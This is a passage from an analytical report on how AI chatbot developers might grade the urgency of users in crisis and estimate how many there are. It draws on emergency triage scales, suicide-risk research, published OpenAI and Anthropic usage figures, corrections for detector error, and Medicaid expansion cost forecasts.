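| 5 or more | 89 | 11 | 1,196 |
| 6 or more | 76 | 24 | 774 |

Raising the threshold by one point avoids 422 false alarms but misses 13 more patients, which is about 32 false alarms avoided for each extra miss. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how burdensome a false alarm is and how harmful a delay is.

Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025), in *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, estimated delays in care for 5,929 patients with one of three emergencies. Under-triaged patients with bleeding around the brain waited 118 minutes for an order for blood-pressure drugs, compared with 85 minutes for correctly triaged ones. Under-triaged patients with a torn aorta waited 48 minutes for a similar order, compared with 31. The researchers did not measure whether these delays harmed the patients.

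Under-triaging heart attack patients changed the time to order an ECG by less than a minute, because the hospitals had a rule that let triage nurses start one quickly. A developer could similarly run a fast check for everyone who mentions a certain danger, so that scoring errors do less harm.

Under-triage mostly harms the person whose need was underestimated. Over-triage mostly harms other people in the queue, and that harm is harder to see because no record shows whose treatment it delayed. In a chatbot, over-triage can also affect the user directly. For example, a novelist writing a death scene may get a helpline number or find out that a stranger has read the draft.

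### What a score should predict

Most designers of early warning scores have tested them on how well they predict deaths, cardiac arrests or admissions to intensive care. But *Dynamic early warning scores for predicting clinical deterioration* points out that the purpose of such a score is to find patients who need urgent intervention. Successful treatment can prevent the outcomes used in these tests, so an alert that leads to timely antibiotics and recovery on the ward counts as a false alarm.

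A score that predicts well may still not help patients. Scott, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Does the use of National Early Warning Scores (NEWS or NEWS2)*, reviewed 20 studies comparing care with and without the score. Combined results from 11 of them suggested that using it lowered the odds of dying in hospital by 21%. The reviewers had low certainty in this result, partly because 17 of the 20 studies only compared results before and after a hospital adopted the score, when other things may also have changed.

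An outcome that is easy to measure can also favour some people over others. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The algorithm scored long-term risk rather than acuity, but a designer of acuity scores could make the same mistake in choosing what to measure.

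The algorithm predicted what each patient would cost, as a stand-in for how much care they would need. But the US health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, because Black patients have less access to care. The researchers compared the algorithm's scores with the medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one hospital. At the score that led to automatic enrolment in the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Correcting the disparity would have raised Black patients' share of those chosen from 17.7% to 46.5%.

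A developer would repeat this error if it trained an acuity score on the number of messages people send or how often they ask for a human. Someone who needs help but says little would then get a low score.

California has designed a system that also identifies people who use too little care. It covers Medi-Cal, the state's public insurance, mainly for people on low incomes. The *Risk Stratification, Segmentation, and Tiering Transparency Document* (2025), from the state's Department of Health Care Services (DHCS), describes five models for adults and five for children. In each set, two models predict physical or mental health crises, one predicts social risk, and two predict whether people with known health problems will go without recommended care. A person's highest result determines their overall level, so someone who never sees a doctor can still be placed in the highest level. Underuse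 was among the main reasons for placing adults in that level.

The department limited the top level to about 10% of members to match what health plans could handle. In testing, about 57% of the adults in this level had one of the predicted outcomes within a year, but they made up only 23% of all adults who had one. If the level held 10% of adults, these figures imply that roughly a quarter of all adults had such an outcome. Even a perfect model could then have placed only about 40% of them in the top level, so the limit accounts for many of the adults it missed.

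The underuse models rely on insurance records, so they are likely to miss people whose illness no doctor has recorded. In July 2025, DHCS had not yet decided whether to adopt the system formally.

### The test of suicide risk

Suicide is rare even among people at raised risk, which makes it very hard to predict for an individual. Franklin and colleagues (2017) reviewed 365 studies from 50 years and found that risk factors predicted suicidal thoughts and behaviour only slightly better than chance. Large and colleagues (2016) pooled studies that had divided psychiatric patients into higher-risk and lower-risk groups. The higher-risk groups included 56% of the patients who later died by suicide and 21% of those who did not.

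Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients die by suicide over five years. At those rates, the high-risk group would contain 112 of them and 2,058 other people, so about 95% of the group would not die by suicide. The other 88 deaths, almost half of the total, would occur among patients labelled lower risk, whom a hospital would turn away if it treated only the high-risk group.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which writes clinical guidance for England, drew the same conclusion in its 2022 guideline on self-harm. The guideline tells staff not to use scales, or categories of low, medium and high risk, to predict suicide or repeated self-harm, or to decide who gets treatment or who can go home. It says staff should focus on what the person needs and how to keep that person safe.

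Someone who accepts this evidence can still argue that a score should determine how fast help comes. An ESI nurse places a suicidal patient in level 2 based on the patient's present state, without estimating whether they will be alive in five years. Speed may matter a great deal: Deisenhammer and colleagues (2009) interviewed 82 people after a suicide attempt, and nearly half said they had first thought of that attempt no more than ten minutes before making it. NICE's wording seems to allow this use, since it objects to prediction and rationing.

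However, a long enough wait amounts to a refusal. If a clinic sees its most urgent patients within an hour and its least urgent after three months, many of the least urgent will give up, and the score will have determined who gets treatment. The argument works only if everyone gets help within a time they can reasonably wait. A chatbot is well placed to meet this condition because it can answer every user immediately and use the score only to order the queue for human review.

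### Acuity signals in a conversation

A person's statements about their intentions are probably the most useful sign. The Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a widely used clinical questionnaire, divides suicidal thinking into five levels of increasing severity: a wish to be dead, active suicidal thoughts, thoughts of a method, some intent to act, and a specific plan with intent. A classifier could assign a user's statements to these levels, though people seldom express themselves so neatly.

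Timing affects urgency separately. A plan for tonight is more urgent than the same plan for some day after a parent has died.

Loss of contact with reality is another sign. A user who believes a stranger has replaced their sister may be in no immediate danger, but the case becomes urgent if they decide to confront her.

Length and trend of use are weaker signs. Someone who goes from 20 minutes a day to six hours a night may be becoming manic or may have started writing a novel. A change from the person's own habits is still more informative than total use, because normal use varies from person to person, just as normal vital signs vary between patients whom NEWS2 scores against average ranges. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations. This makes a bad answer more likely but doesn't mean that the user's need is more urgent.

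A developer could check for the most serious of these signs first, as an ESI nurse does. If the developer instead added up points for the signs, as NEWS2 does, a short, calm message about a plan for tonight might score lower than a long, miserable conversation with no danger in it. One possible scale, which nobody appears to have tested, has five levels.

| Level | What the conversation contains |
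|---|---|
| 1 | An emergency in progress, such as crushing chest pain or self-harm that has already happened |
| 2 | Intent to harm oneself or someone else soon, or a delusion the person is about to act on |
| 3 | Suicidal thoughts without intent or a plan, or a delusion that has grown over several days |
| 4 | Distress with no sign of danger |
| 5 | None of these |

A sharp change in use could prompt a second look at someone in level 4 or 5, much as abnormal vital signs do in a hospital, but that change alone would be a poor reason to put anyone in level 2. All five levels here concern urgency, unlike the ESI's, so the developer would have to estimate the work at each level separately.

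### What developers have published

Developers have published little about grading urgency. OpenAI's MentalHealthBench labels its synthetic conversations as non-acute, high-risk or emergency, which amounts to a three-level acuity scale. But its designers wrote the conversations to fit those categories, so the labels don't show how accurately anyone could sort real conversations.

In October 2025, OpenAI described how it identifies real conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. This is a yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't distinguish someone who may act tonight from someone who may act some day. Anthropic described a classifier in December 2025 that also makes a yes-or-no decision, offering crisis resources when a conversation suggests a risk of suicide or self-harm. In OpenAI's project, clinicians who rated the model's answers agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the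 time. They were rating answers rather than urgency, but their disagreement suggests that experts would also disagree about many acuity levels.

No developer appears to have published both a graded scale and its rates of under-triage and over-triage in real conversations. Outside tests give only hints. For example, parental alerts were missing on the Youth AI Safety Institute's new accounts, which may have been a form of under-triage.

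### What a text-only service cannot observe

A chatbot that only receives text can directly assess only one of the seven items in NEWS2, new confusion, and only in part. A triage nurse can see that a patient is pale, hear them wheeze and smell alcohol, but a chatbot has no direct way to tell whether the user has been drinking, whether anyone is in the next room, or whether what the user describes is fiction.

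The Royal College of Physicians tells staff to assume that a patient's confusion is new when they are unsure. In a hospital, a wrong assumption usually leads to one unnecessary review. Applying the same rule to chatbot users could give reviewers far more cases than they could read, because many users write in a second language, type carelessly or play a character.

A chatbot can make up for some of this by asking users direct questions, such as whether they are thinking about suicide and whether they have a plan. A classifier that reads the conversation afterwards can't do that. But users have to be willing to answer, and if they become more guarded, their acuity will appear to fall.

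A user's silence is especially hard to interpret. A nurse can examine a patient who stops responding and assign level 1 if they are unconscious. But a user who stops typing in the middle of a crisis may have fallen asleep, phoned a friend or hurt themselves, and the log looks the same in each case.

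## Counting rare high-risk users

In the fictitious service from the first section, 0.2% of weekly users were acute. OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT are similar. Shares this small are hard to measure, and estimates of them can change severalfold depending on what the developer counts, over what period, and how often its detector is wrong.

### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates the share of users who showed signs of each of three kinds of trouble in a given week. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, and Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts those shares into numbers of people.

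| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

To get these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, had outside mental health experts check its definitions, and estimated how common such conversations were in its traffic. Heightened attachment means showing signs of being attached to the model at the expense of one's relationships, well-being or obligations, so just enjoying a chat with ChatGPT doesn't count. OpenAI did not publish the size of its sample or the error rates of its detector.

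The company called this an initial analysis and warned that the numbers might "change materially" as its definitions, its methods and its users' behaviour changed. It also noted that some users show more than one type of risk. The three shares add up to 0.37%, but if the groups overlapped as much as possible, the total could be as low as 0.15%. Among 800 million users, that is between 1.2 million and about 3 million people.

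Even 3 million would leave out some high-risk users. OpenAI chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies and very intense, and it relied on its suicide work to cover the most acute depression. The estimates don't include people with eating disorders, violent partners or chest pain unless they also show one of the three signs. The estimates also don't show whether ChatGPT contributed to the distress.

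OpenAI appears to have published new totals since then, but no new shares. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, and OpenAI was reporting more than one billion by September. If 0.15% of one billion users still showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, that would be 1.5 million people a week. But the share may have changed as new people joined, and OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable with earlier ones.

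### Users, conversations and messages

The share of messages in the table is always smaller than the share of users, because people in trouble also write about other things. For any one sign, the two are related as follows:

share of messages = share of users × (messages per affected user ÷ messages per average user) × share of affected users' messages that show the sign

For psychosis and mania, the share of messages (0.01%) is a seventh of the share of users (0.07%). If affected users send as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages shows signs of either condition. If they send twice as many, it is about one in 14. Both figures are rough because the 0.01% is rounded and could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%. This calculation doesn't work for the suicide figures because OpenAI used a broader definition for messages than for users, which included implicit signs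 and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

A developer could also count high-risk conversations, whose share can be smaller or larger than the share of high-risk users. Suppose a service has 1,000 users in a week. One of them is in crisis and has six conversations of 20 messages each. Each of the others has three conversations of five messages. When the person in crisis mentions the crisis in a conversation, they do so in eight messages.

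| | Crisis comes up in one conversation | Crisis comes up in all six |
|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| Share of conversations | 0.03% | 0.20% |
| Share of messages | 0.05% | 0.32% |

Whether to count conversations or users should depend on what the developer plans to do. The number of conversations determines the work if staff will read every worrying one, but the number of users matters more if they will contact each person once. With the figures in the first column, a developer that multiplied a published share of conversations by its number of users would expect a third of the true number of people in crisis.

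### A week or a year

OpenAI's 0.15% figure covers a single week. The number of people over a year depends on how often the same people reappear in later weeks.

At one extreme, the same people show the sign every week, so the yearly share is also 0.15%. At the other, every user has an independent 0.15% chance of showing it each week. The chance of not showing it in 52 weeks is then 0.9985^52, or 92.5%, so 7.5% of users show it at least once during the year. For 800 million people who use the service every week, the two extremes are 1.2 million and 60 million.

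The true figure is probably in between. If each crisis lasts four weeks and nobody has more than one, about 2% of users have one in a year. A developer would have to follow the same accounts for months to measure the actual share, which is more intrusive than counting each week separately.

A weekly count also overrepresents people in long crises. Suppose 1,000 users are each in crisis for one week of the year, while 20 are in crisis all year. In a typical week, the developer will find about 19 of the first group and all 20 of the second. About half the people it finds are in a long crisis, although they make up 2% of those who had a crisis that year. Safeguards based on what reviewers see in one week may therefore suit long crises better than short ones.

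The weekly figure is the right one for deciding how many reviewers to have on duty. The yearly figure is more useful for a safeguard that people must set up in advance, because anyone who will have a crisis this year could benefit from setting it up now. One example is the "trusted contact" feature that OpenAI announced in February 2026, which lets adults name someone to notify if they may need support.

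Confusing weekly and annual rates can also make chatbot users look much healthier than they are. Platformer cites a National Alliance on Mental Illness figure that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024. That is 84 times OpenAI's 0.15%, but it covers a year, while OpenAI's figure covers a week. The figures also differ in what they count (serious thoughts versus explicit signs of planning or intent), which ages and countries they cover, and whether people answered a survey question or raised the subject themselves with a chatbot.

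### Three per cent or nearly a third

Two well-known figures on emotional support from AI seem to contradict each other. Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) reports that only 2.9% of Claude conversations were "affective". A survey covered in the press in November 2026 found that nearly a third of adult AI users had turned to AI for emotional or mental health support.

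Anthropic defines affective conversations as personal exchanges that people start because of an emotional or psychological need, including counselling, coaching, relationship advice, companionship, and romantic or sexual roleplay. It randomly sampled 4,459,238 conversations from free and Pro accounts over 13 days in April 2025, and a Claude model sorted them. Anthropic excluded requests to produce content, such as stories or blog posts, and roleplay with fewer than four user messages, which left 131,484 affective conversations. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

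Of 584 Israeli adults surveyed, 29.3% had turned to AI for emotional support or coping advice, rising to 47.0% of those in severe distress, according to *AI-Mediated Mental Health Support*. The respondents came from an online panel surveyed in November 2025, a year before the results made the news, and all had used a tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini at least once in the previous year, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Каждый третий пользователь обращается к ИИ за психологической помощью. Израильское исследование* (2026).

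The survey in Gawel's *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (2026) counted anyone who had sought support even once, so a person with one such conversation among hundreds would count. The one-third in the title is therefore not the share of users who regularly seek support.

Simple arithmetic can reconcile the two figures. If 29.3% of users seek support and a tenth of their conversations are for support, then 2.9% of all conversations are for support, provided that everyone has the same number of conversations. Nobody has measured whether that share is actually a tenth. Anthropic did not analyze individual users, and the two studies covered different products, countries and kinds of conversation. But the example is plausible enough that neither figure gives a reason to doubt the other.

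Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) reports no more than 1.15 conversations per user in any affective category. Anthropic correctly uses this figure to show that a few heavy users did not dominate the sample. But a small random sample would seldom include the same user twice, even if some users came back every day, so the figure does not show how often people return for more support.

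Definitions can change the results as much as denominators can. In another Anthropic analysis, of one million conversations, about 6% involved people asking for personal advice, according to an article from the University of Michigan. That is twice the affective share, but 11% of those requests concerned personal finance, and others were about whether to take a job or move to a new city. Survey figures vary too. In a survey of 19,000 adults in 18 countries by the insurer AXA and the polling company Ipsos, more than six in ten people sought mental health advice through AI (Euronews, 2026), over twice the Israeli figure.

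For a forecast of high-risk users, the Israeli survey's breakdown by distress is more useful than its headline figure. Distress was the main predictor of who sought support. After adjusting for distress, the researchers found that people who tend to avoid emotional closeness were less likely to turn to AI, even when in need. A count based on conversations will miss many of these people. Everyone in the survey already used AI, so the 47% figure can't be used to judge whether distressed people are more likely than others to start using it.

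### Correcting for a detector's mistakes

When a developer runs a detector over its traffic, the share of users it flags consists of true cases and false alarms:

flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

Solving this for prevalence gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

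The top line removes the false alarms, and dividing by the bottom line allows for the cases the detector missed.

Suppose 0.15% of a service's 1 million users are in crisis and the detector has 80% sensitivity. The table compares two levels of specificity.

| | Specificity of 99.9% | Specificity of 99.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Users in crisis | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| Users in crisis whom the detector flags | 1,200 | 1,200 |
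| Other users whom it flags | 999 | 4,993 |
| All users whom it flags | 2,199 (0.22%) | 6,193 (0.62%) |
| Share of flags that are right | 55% | 19% |

With a specificity of 99.9%, the corrected rate is (0.22% + 99.9% − 100%) ÷ (80% + 99.9% − 100%), or 0.12% ÷ 79.9%, which gives the true rate of 0.15%. Without the correction, the developer would overestimate the number of people in crisis by almost half, or by a factor of four if the specificity were 99.5%.

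The share of flags that are correct is called the positive predictive value. At 19%, a reviewer has to read about five flagged cases to find one person in crisis. That may be acceptable if a false alarm only puts a helpline number on the screen. It is much harder to accept if the service alerts a relative, because it would do so by mistake for about 5,000 users a week.

The positive predictive value also depends on how common the cases are. In a test set where 10% of users are in crisis, the detector with 99.5% specificity would be right for about 95% of the users it flags. A developer that expected the same in real traffic would be wrong, because far fewer users there are in crisis.

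OpenAI makes a similar point in a footnote. It says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of unsafe conversations, just as a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may still flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI also estimates that one message in 10,000 shows signs of psychosis or mania. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one message in 1,000 would produce about ten false alarms for every message that showed those signs.

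False alarms also add up for people who write a lot. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one ordinary message in 10,000, and one flag is enough to count a user as being in crisis. Someone who sends 100 ordinary messages a week has about a 1% chance of being wrongly counted that week, which is almost seven times the true prevalence in the example. So a developer that counts users has to measure its detector's specificity per user, even if the detector classifies individual messages.

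### When the error rates are uncertain

The correction works in the table because the error rates there are exact. In practice the developer has to estimate them, and a small error in the specificity estimate can make the result badly wrong. With a flagged share of 0.22% and a sensitivity of 80%, the corrected prevalence would be as follows.

| Assumed specificity | Corrected prevalence |
|---|---|
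| 99.95% | 0.21% |
| 99.9% | 0.15% |
| 99.85% | 0.09% |
| 99.8% | 0.03% |
| 99.7% | Below zero |

A negative result means the assumed specificity is wrong. If the detector flagged 0.3% of ordinary users, it would flag more than 0.22% of all users even if nobody was in crisis. Errors in the assumed sensitivity change the estimate less. If sensitivity were 60% instead of 80%, the corrected prevalence would be 0.20%.

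Measuring specificity this precisely takes a lot of work. Suppose experts identify 10,000 users who are definitely not in crisis, and the detector flags ten of them. The best estimate of specificity is 99.9%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 99.82% to 99.95%. The corrected prevalence could then be from about 0.05% to 0.2%.

Having experts review a sample of the flagged users is cheaper. If they find that 55% of 500 flagged users are in crisis, then about 0.12% of all users are both flagged and in crisis (0.22% × 55%), with a margin of error of less than a tenth of that figure. Dividing by the sensitivity of 80% gives 0.15% again. With this method, the developer doesn't need to know the specificity, but still has to find out how many cases the detector misses. That is difficult because only 300 of the nearly 998,000 unflagged users in the example are in crisis, so a random sample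 of 10,000 unflagged users would include about three who are in crisis.

OpenAI did not say whether it had corrected its estimates for detector errors. If 0.15% was the raw share of users flagged, and the detector had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, the true share would be about 0.06%, or 500,000 people instead of 1.2 million. If the detector made no false alarms but missed half the cases, the true share would be 0.3%, or 2.4 million people. These error rates are invented, and show only that ordinary detector errors could make the published figure too high or too low by a factor of two.

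The same problem affects Anthropic's 2.9% figure. To check Claude's sorting, human raters labelled 100 conversations that users had agreed to share, for instance by submitting feedback, and agreed with Claude about the type of conversation 84.3% of the time. That is respectable for overlapping categories, but the correction needs separate rates for false alarms and misses, which an overall agreement rate doesn't provide. If Claude had wrongly labelled just 1% of the other conversations as affective, a third of the 2.9% would be false alarms.

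In a separate check on about 116,000 conversations, Claude judged which ones were emotionally significant to the user. Anthropic had not counted 14% of those in any affective category. Many involved requests for medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which Anthropic had excluded on purpose. A safety planner might have wanted to keep the medical ones, since a person who asks calmly about an overdose could be at high risk.

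### Starting from the general population

A developer that hasn't launched yet has no users to count. It can start from how common a problem is in the general population and adjust for how its users may differ from that population. Surveys provide these figures for many conditions, and they include people who would never mention the problem to a chatbot.

The adjustments are the difficult part. Suppose a company plans a study assistant for American students aged 18 to 25 and wants to know how many will tell it about suicidal plans or intent in a given week. It starts from the 12.6% who had serious thoughts of suicide in a year and guesses that a twentieth of them have a plan or intent in any one week, which gives 0.63%. It then guesses that these students are twice as likely as others to use the assistant, which raises the figure to about 1.3%. Finally, it guesses that a quarter of those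 who use it will say so explicitly, which gives a forecast of about 0.3%.

Only the first number comes from a survey. If each of the three guesses could be off by a factor of two in either direction, the true share could be anywhere from 0.04% to 2.5%.

Some evidence supports the guess about selection. Neuroscience News reports that students with severe depression, severe anxiety or active suicidality were about twice as likely as others to use AI for psychological relief, but that doesn't mean they are twice as likely to use AI at all. A ratio of two may be a reasonable starting point for a wellbeing app. For a study assistant, the ratio may be closer to one, because most students would use it to pass their exams, whatever their state of mind. Distress would then mainly affect what they say to it, which is the third guess.

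### Borrowing from a similar product

The developer could instead use the rate from an existing product. At OpenAI's rate of 0.15%, the developer of a general chatbot with 2 million weekly users would expect about 3,000 of them to show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The rate comes from real conversations, so it reflects both how many users are in crisis in a given week and what they choose to tell a chatbot. This makes it a better starting point than a population survey if the two products are alike.

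Two AI systems may differ in more than their users. Less than 0.1% of Claude conversations involved romantic or sexual roleplay, which Anthropic attributes to Claude's training to discourage it. A model trained to encourage roleplay would get more of it, even from the same people. Anthropic also had only adult users, and warns that patterns of use may be very different in products built for companionship or therapy. Forecasting one system's use from another's can therefore repeat the kind of mistake California made when it forecast the costs of its new high-risk health insurance pool from those of the older one.

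A borrowed rate also includes the errors of someone else's detector. If OpenAI's figure is too low because its detector misses half the cases, a developer with a detector that catches them all will find twice as many cases as it forecast and may wrongly conclude that its users are worse off than ChatGPT's.

Developers also have few existing rates to use. McBain and colleagues studied how common mental health discussions are in public collections of AI conversations. In August 2026, they called for standardised reporting so that researchers, clinicians and regulators could compare chatbots (epocrates, 2026). Until reporting is standardised, a developer could ask other companies for unpublished information under an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic shared some with Transluce, though they may be less willing to help a competitor.

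### Running a pilot

A pilot lets the developer observe users of its own product, using its own detector and definitions. The developer doesn't have to guess how often the people who take part confide in a chatbot. The pilot needs safeguards from the first day because some users may be in crisis.

A pilot's main weakness is its small size. At a prevalence of 0.15%, a pilot with 1,000 users will contain one or two people in crisis in a typical week, and has a 22% chance of containing none. To estimate the share of users in crisis to within about 20% either way, the developer needs roughly 96 cases, which means 64,000 users, a number many companies would consider a launch.

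The people in a pilot may also be unusual, since early testers often include software enthusiasts and friends of the staff. They may hide their troubles because they know someone is reading their conversations. New users may also need weeks to trust a chatbot with anything painful, so a short pilot would miss some people who would later confide in it.

### When a pilot finds nobody

If a developer's pilot finds no one in crisis, the rule of three provides a more cautious figure than zero for its forecast. When none of n users has the problem, the developer can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 3 ÷ n.

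The rule follows from the chance of seeing no cases. If the true share is p, the chance that one user has no crisis is 1 − p, and the chance that none of n independent users has one is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3 ÷ n.

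| Users in the pilot, none in crisis | Upper limit | People in crisis per week, at most, among 1 million users |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.15% | 1,500 |
| 20,000 | 0.015% | 150 |

A pilot with 1,000 users and no cases is therefore compatible with twice the rate that OpenAI reported. It can still be useful for the study assistant, because it would rule out most of the forecast range of 0.04% to 2.5%.

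The rule assumes that the developer would have noticed every case. If its detector has a sensitivity of 80%, the limit rises to 3 ÷ (0.8 × n), or about 0.38% for 1,000 users. With a sensitivity of 50%, it doubles to 0.6%. The developer also has to count people rather than messages, since 1,000 users who send 50 messages each are still 1,000 independent cases. Running the pilot for ten weeks with the same users doesn't give the developer 10,000 independent cases either, because someone who is well this week will probably be well next week.

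Finally, the limit applies only to people like those in the pilot. If a company recruited 20,000 testers through its employees' friends and professional contacts and found nobody in crisis, it could be fairly confident that fewer than 0.015% of such people would be in crisis in a given week. But it would have learned very little about strangers who download the app in the middle of the night.

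## How users and their needs change after launch

How often users need help can change after launch for three reasons. New users may bring a backlog of old problems, which shrinks as they get help. Later users may differ from early ones. And using the service may create need, for instance if a lonely person comes to depend on a chatbot and sees less of their friends.

A developer should plan differently for each. It can meet a backlog with temporary staff. If the population is shifting, the developer has to forecast who will join next and what they will need. If using the product creates needs, the load grows the longer people stay, and changing the product may help more than hiring reviewers.

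### The Medicaid expansion

Medicaid is the US public insurance programme for people on low incomes. In states that chose to take part, the Affordable Care Act opened it in January 2014 to almost all adults under 65 with incomes below 138% of the federal poverty level. Many of them had been uninsured, so planners expected pent-up demand for care in the first months.

In 2013, actuaries at CMS, which oversees Medicaid, forecast that newly eligible adults would cost 1% less in 2014 than adults already in the programme. In their model, the new group was healthier, partly because the existing group included many pregnant women. They had added about 12% to the forecast for pent-up demand and adverse selection.

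A year later, CMS (2014) estimated that newly eligible adults had cost $5,517 each in 2014, 19% more than the $4,650 for other adults. It still expected the cost to fall to $4,281 in 2015, as the backlog cleared and states learned what the new members needed. But the *2015 Actuarial Report on the Financial Outlook for Medicaid* (Truffer, Wolfe and Rennie, 2015) estimated the 2015 cost at $6,366, 49% above the forecast.

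The table compares the forecasts with their figures. The original 2014 forecast of $4,636 comes from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that drew attention to the revisions.

| Cost per person | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast for newly eligible adults | $4,636 | $4,281 |
| Later estimate for newly eligible adults | $5,488 | $6,366 |
| The same, after expected repayments by insurers | $5,001 | $5,796 |
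| Other adults | $4,914 | $5,159 |

Enrolment also exceeded the actuaries' forecast, reaching the equivalent of 4.3 million full-year members in the 2014 financial year instead of 3.7 million. The errors in enrolment and cost per member both pushed spending up, to $23.9 billion from the roughly $17 billion the forecasts implied, whereas in the Pre-Existing Condition Insurance Plan they had partly cancelled out.

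### Need or price

AJMC's *Medicaid Actuary's Data Latest Evidence That Newly Insured Cost More Than Expected* (2015) attributed the higher costs of newly insured people to medical problems that had gone unaddressed for years.

But most states paid private insurers a fixed monthly amount per member, agreed in advance, instead of paying for each treatment. These payments made up most of the cost in the CMS figures. States had little experience with the new group, so they based their rates on assumptions about how ill its members would be and how much pent-up demand they would bring. Many allowed far more for pent-up demand than the 12% in the federal forecast. The recorded cost therefore partly reflected those assumptions, and it would have been high even if no such demand had appeared.

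*Medicaid Expansion's New Cost Estimate Isn't Alarming*, from CBPP, a think tank that focuses on policy for people on low incomes, argues that the states had simply set their rates too high. It cites a survey in which nearly two-thirds of the expansion states said their costs per member were at or below their projections.

The repayments support this view. Because of the uncertainty, most states had agreed to share the risk with insurers. Some contracts required insurers to return money if they spent less than a set share of the payments they received on care. Others also gave insurers extra money if costs were unexpectedly high. Truffer and colleagues expected insurers to repay the federal government about 9% of the payments for each of the first two years.

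After these repayments, newly eligible adults cost about 2% more than other adults in 2014, close to the original forecast of 1% less. The 2015 forecast still looks poor, because repayments account for just over a quarter ($570) of the $2,085 gap between $4,281 and $6,366. The repayments may understate the effect of high rates, though, because an insurer could keep some of any excess before it had to return money.

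By its next report, CMS had concluded that newly eligible adults cost significantly less than the states had anticipated. It estimated that their average cost fell by 6.9% in 2016, to $5,926. The fall fits both explanations, because states were correcting their rates while any backlog should have been clearing.

### What the insurers' claims showed

Claims are a better measure of need than payments because they record the care that people received. *Early Findings From the ACA's Medicaid Expansion Show Substantial Increases in Costs* (Marko, Kuai and colleagues, 2018) describes an analysis of claims from three insurers. Among people who enrolled in the first half of 2014, claims averaged $324 per member per month in the first six months. They dipped in the next six, then rose to $389 by the end of the study, even after adjustment for age and sex.

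The dip suggests a small backlog, but the later rise is the opposite of what CMS had expected. Spending on prescription drugs almost doubled over two and a half years, while hospital stays made up a shrinking share of costs. We would expect this if doctors were meeting existing needs at first visits and also finding chronic illnesses that required long-term treatment.

Departures could also explain some of the rise. Only about half the members were still enrolled after 18 months, and younger people were more likely to leave. The adjustment for age doesn't account for differences in health between people of the same age. If a healthy 25-year-old finds a job with insurance and a 25-year-old with epilepsy stays, the average cost goes up even though neither has become sicker.

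Anthem's policy institute paid for the analysis, and insurers have an interest in showing that their members are expensive. Even so, the claims somewhat support the view that rates were too high. At $324 a month, a member would cost $3,888 a year, compared with the $5,488 that CMS estimated for 2014. The two figures aren't fully comparable, because the claims leave out hepatitis C drugs and some services, and payments to insurers also cover administration.

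The three explanations predict different patterns in the records.

| | Backlog | Lasting ill health | Rates too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care per person in the first months | High | High | Ordinary |
| Care for the same people a year later | Lower | Still high | Ordinary |
| Share of payments that insurers spend on care | Normal | Normal | Low |

To tell them apart, CMS needed claims for the same people over time, their diagnoses, and each insurer's spending on care. It had none of the claims or health data when it made its forecasts. It published the $4,281 figure for 2015 in July of that year, more than nine months into the financial year, and still didn't know the rates in some states.

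### How long a backlog lasts

Some earlier evidence pointed to a short backlog. When Indiana expanded Medicaid in 2008, members' costs were 20% higher in their first three months, according to *Medicaid expansion under the ACA*.

In the same year, Oregon had too few Medicaid places for everyone on its waiting list and chose people by lottery, which let researchers compare similar people with and without coverage. In the first six months, coverage increased emergency department visits by about 65%, or 0.17 visits per person. If the increase had come from a backlog, it should have faded, but between 18 and 24 months after the lottery it was still 0.15 visits per person, statistically indistinguishable from 0.17. The effect on hospital admissions showed no sign of fading either.

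*Insurance instability and use of emergency and office-based care after gaining coverage*, a study of the 2014 expansion, found a similar jump. When people who had been uninsured for at least a year gained coverage, their emergency visits increased by 33% and their visits to doctors' offices by 47%, relative to people insured throughout. The study covered only the first year after they gained coverage, so it can't show how much of the increase was temporary.

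Planners should therefore be slow to treat high early use as a backlog that will clear. Some of it may be, but in Oregon, where the evidence is strongest, the extra use lasted at least two years.

For an AI developer, the backlog might be worries that people have never told anyone. Suppose 100,000 people join a chatbot every month, nobody leaves, and each user generates an average of 0.3 contacts for the chatbot's reviewers in the first month and 0.1 in each later month.

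| Month | Users | Contacts | Contacts per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 30,000 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 200,000 | 40,000 | 0.20 |
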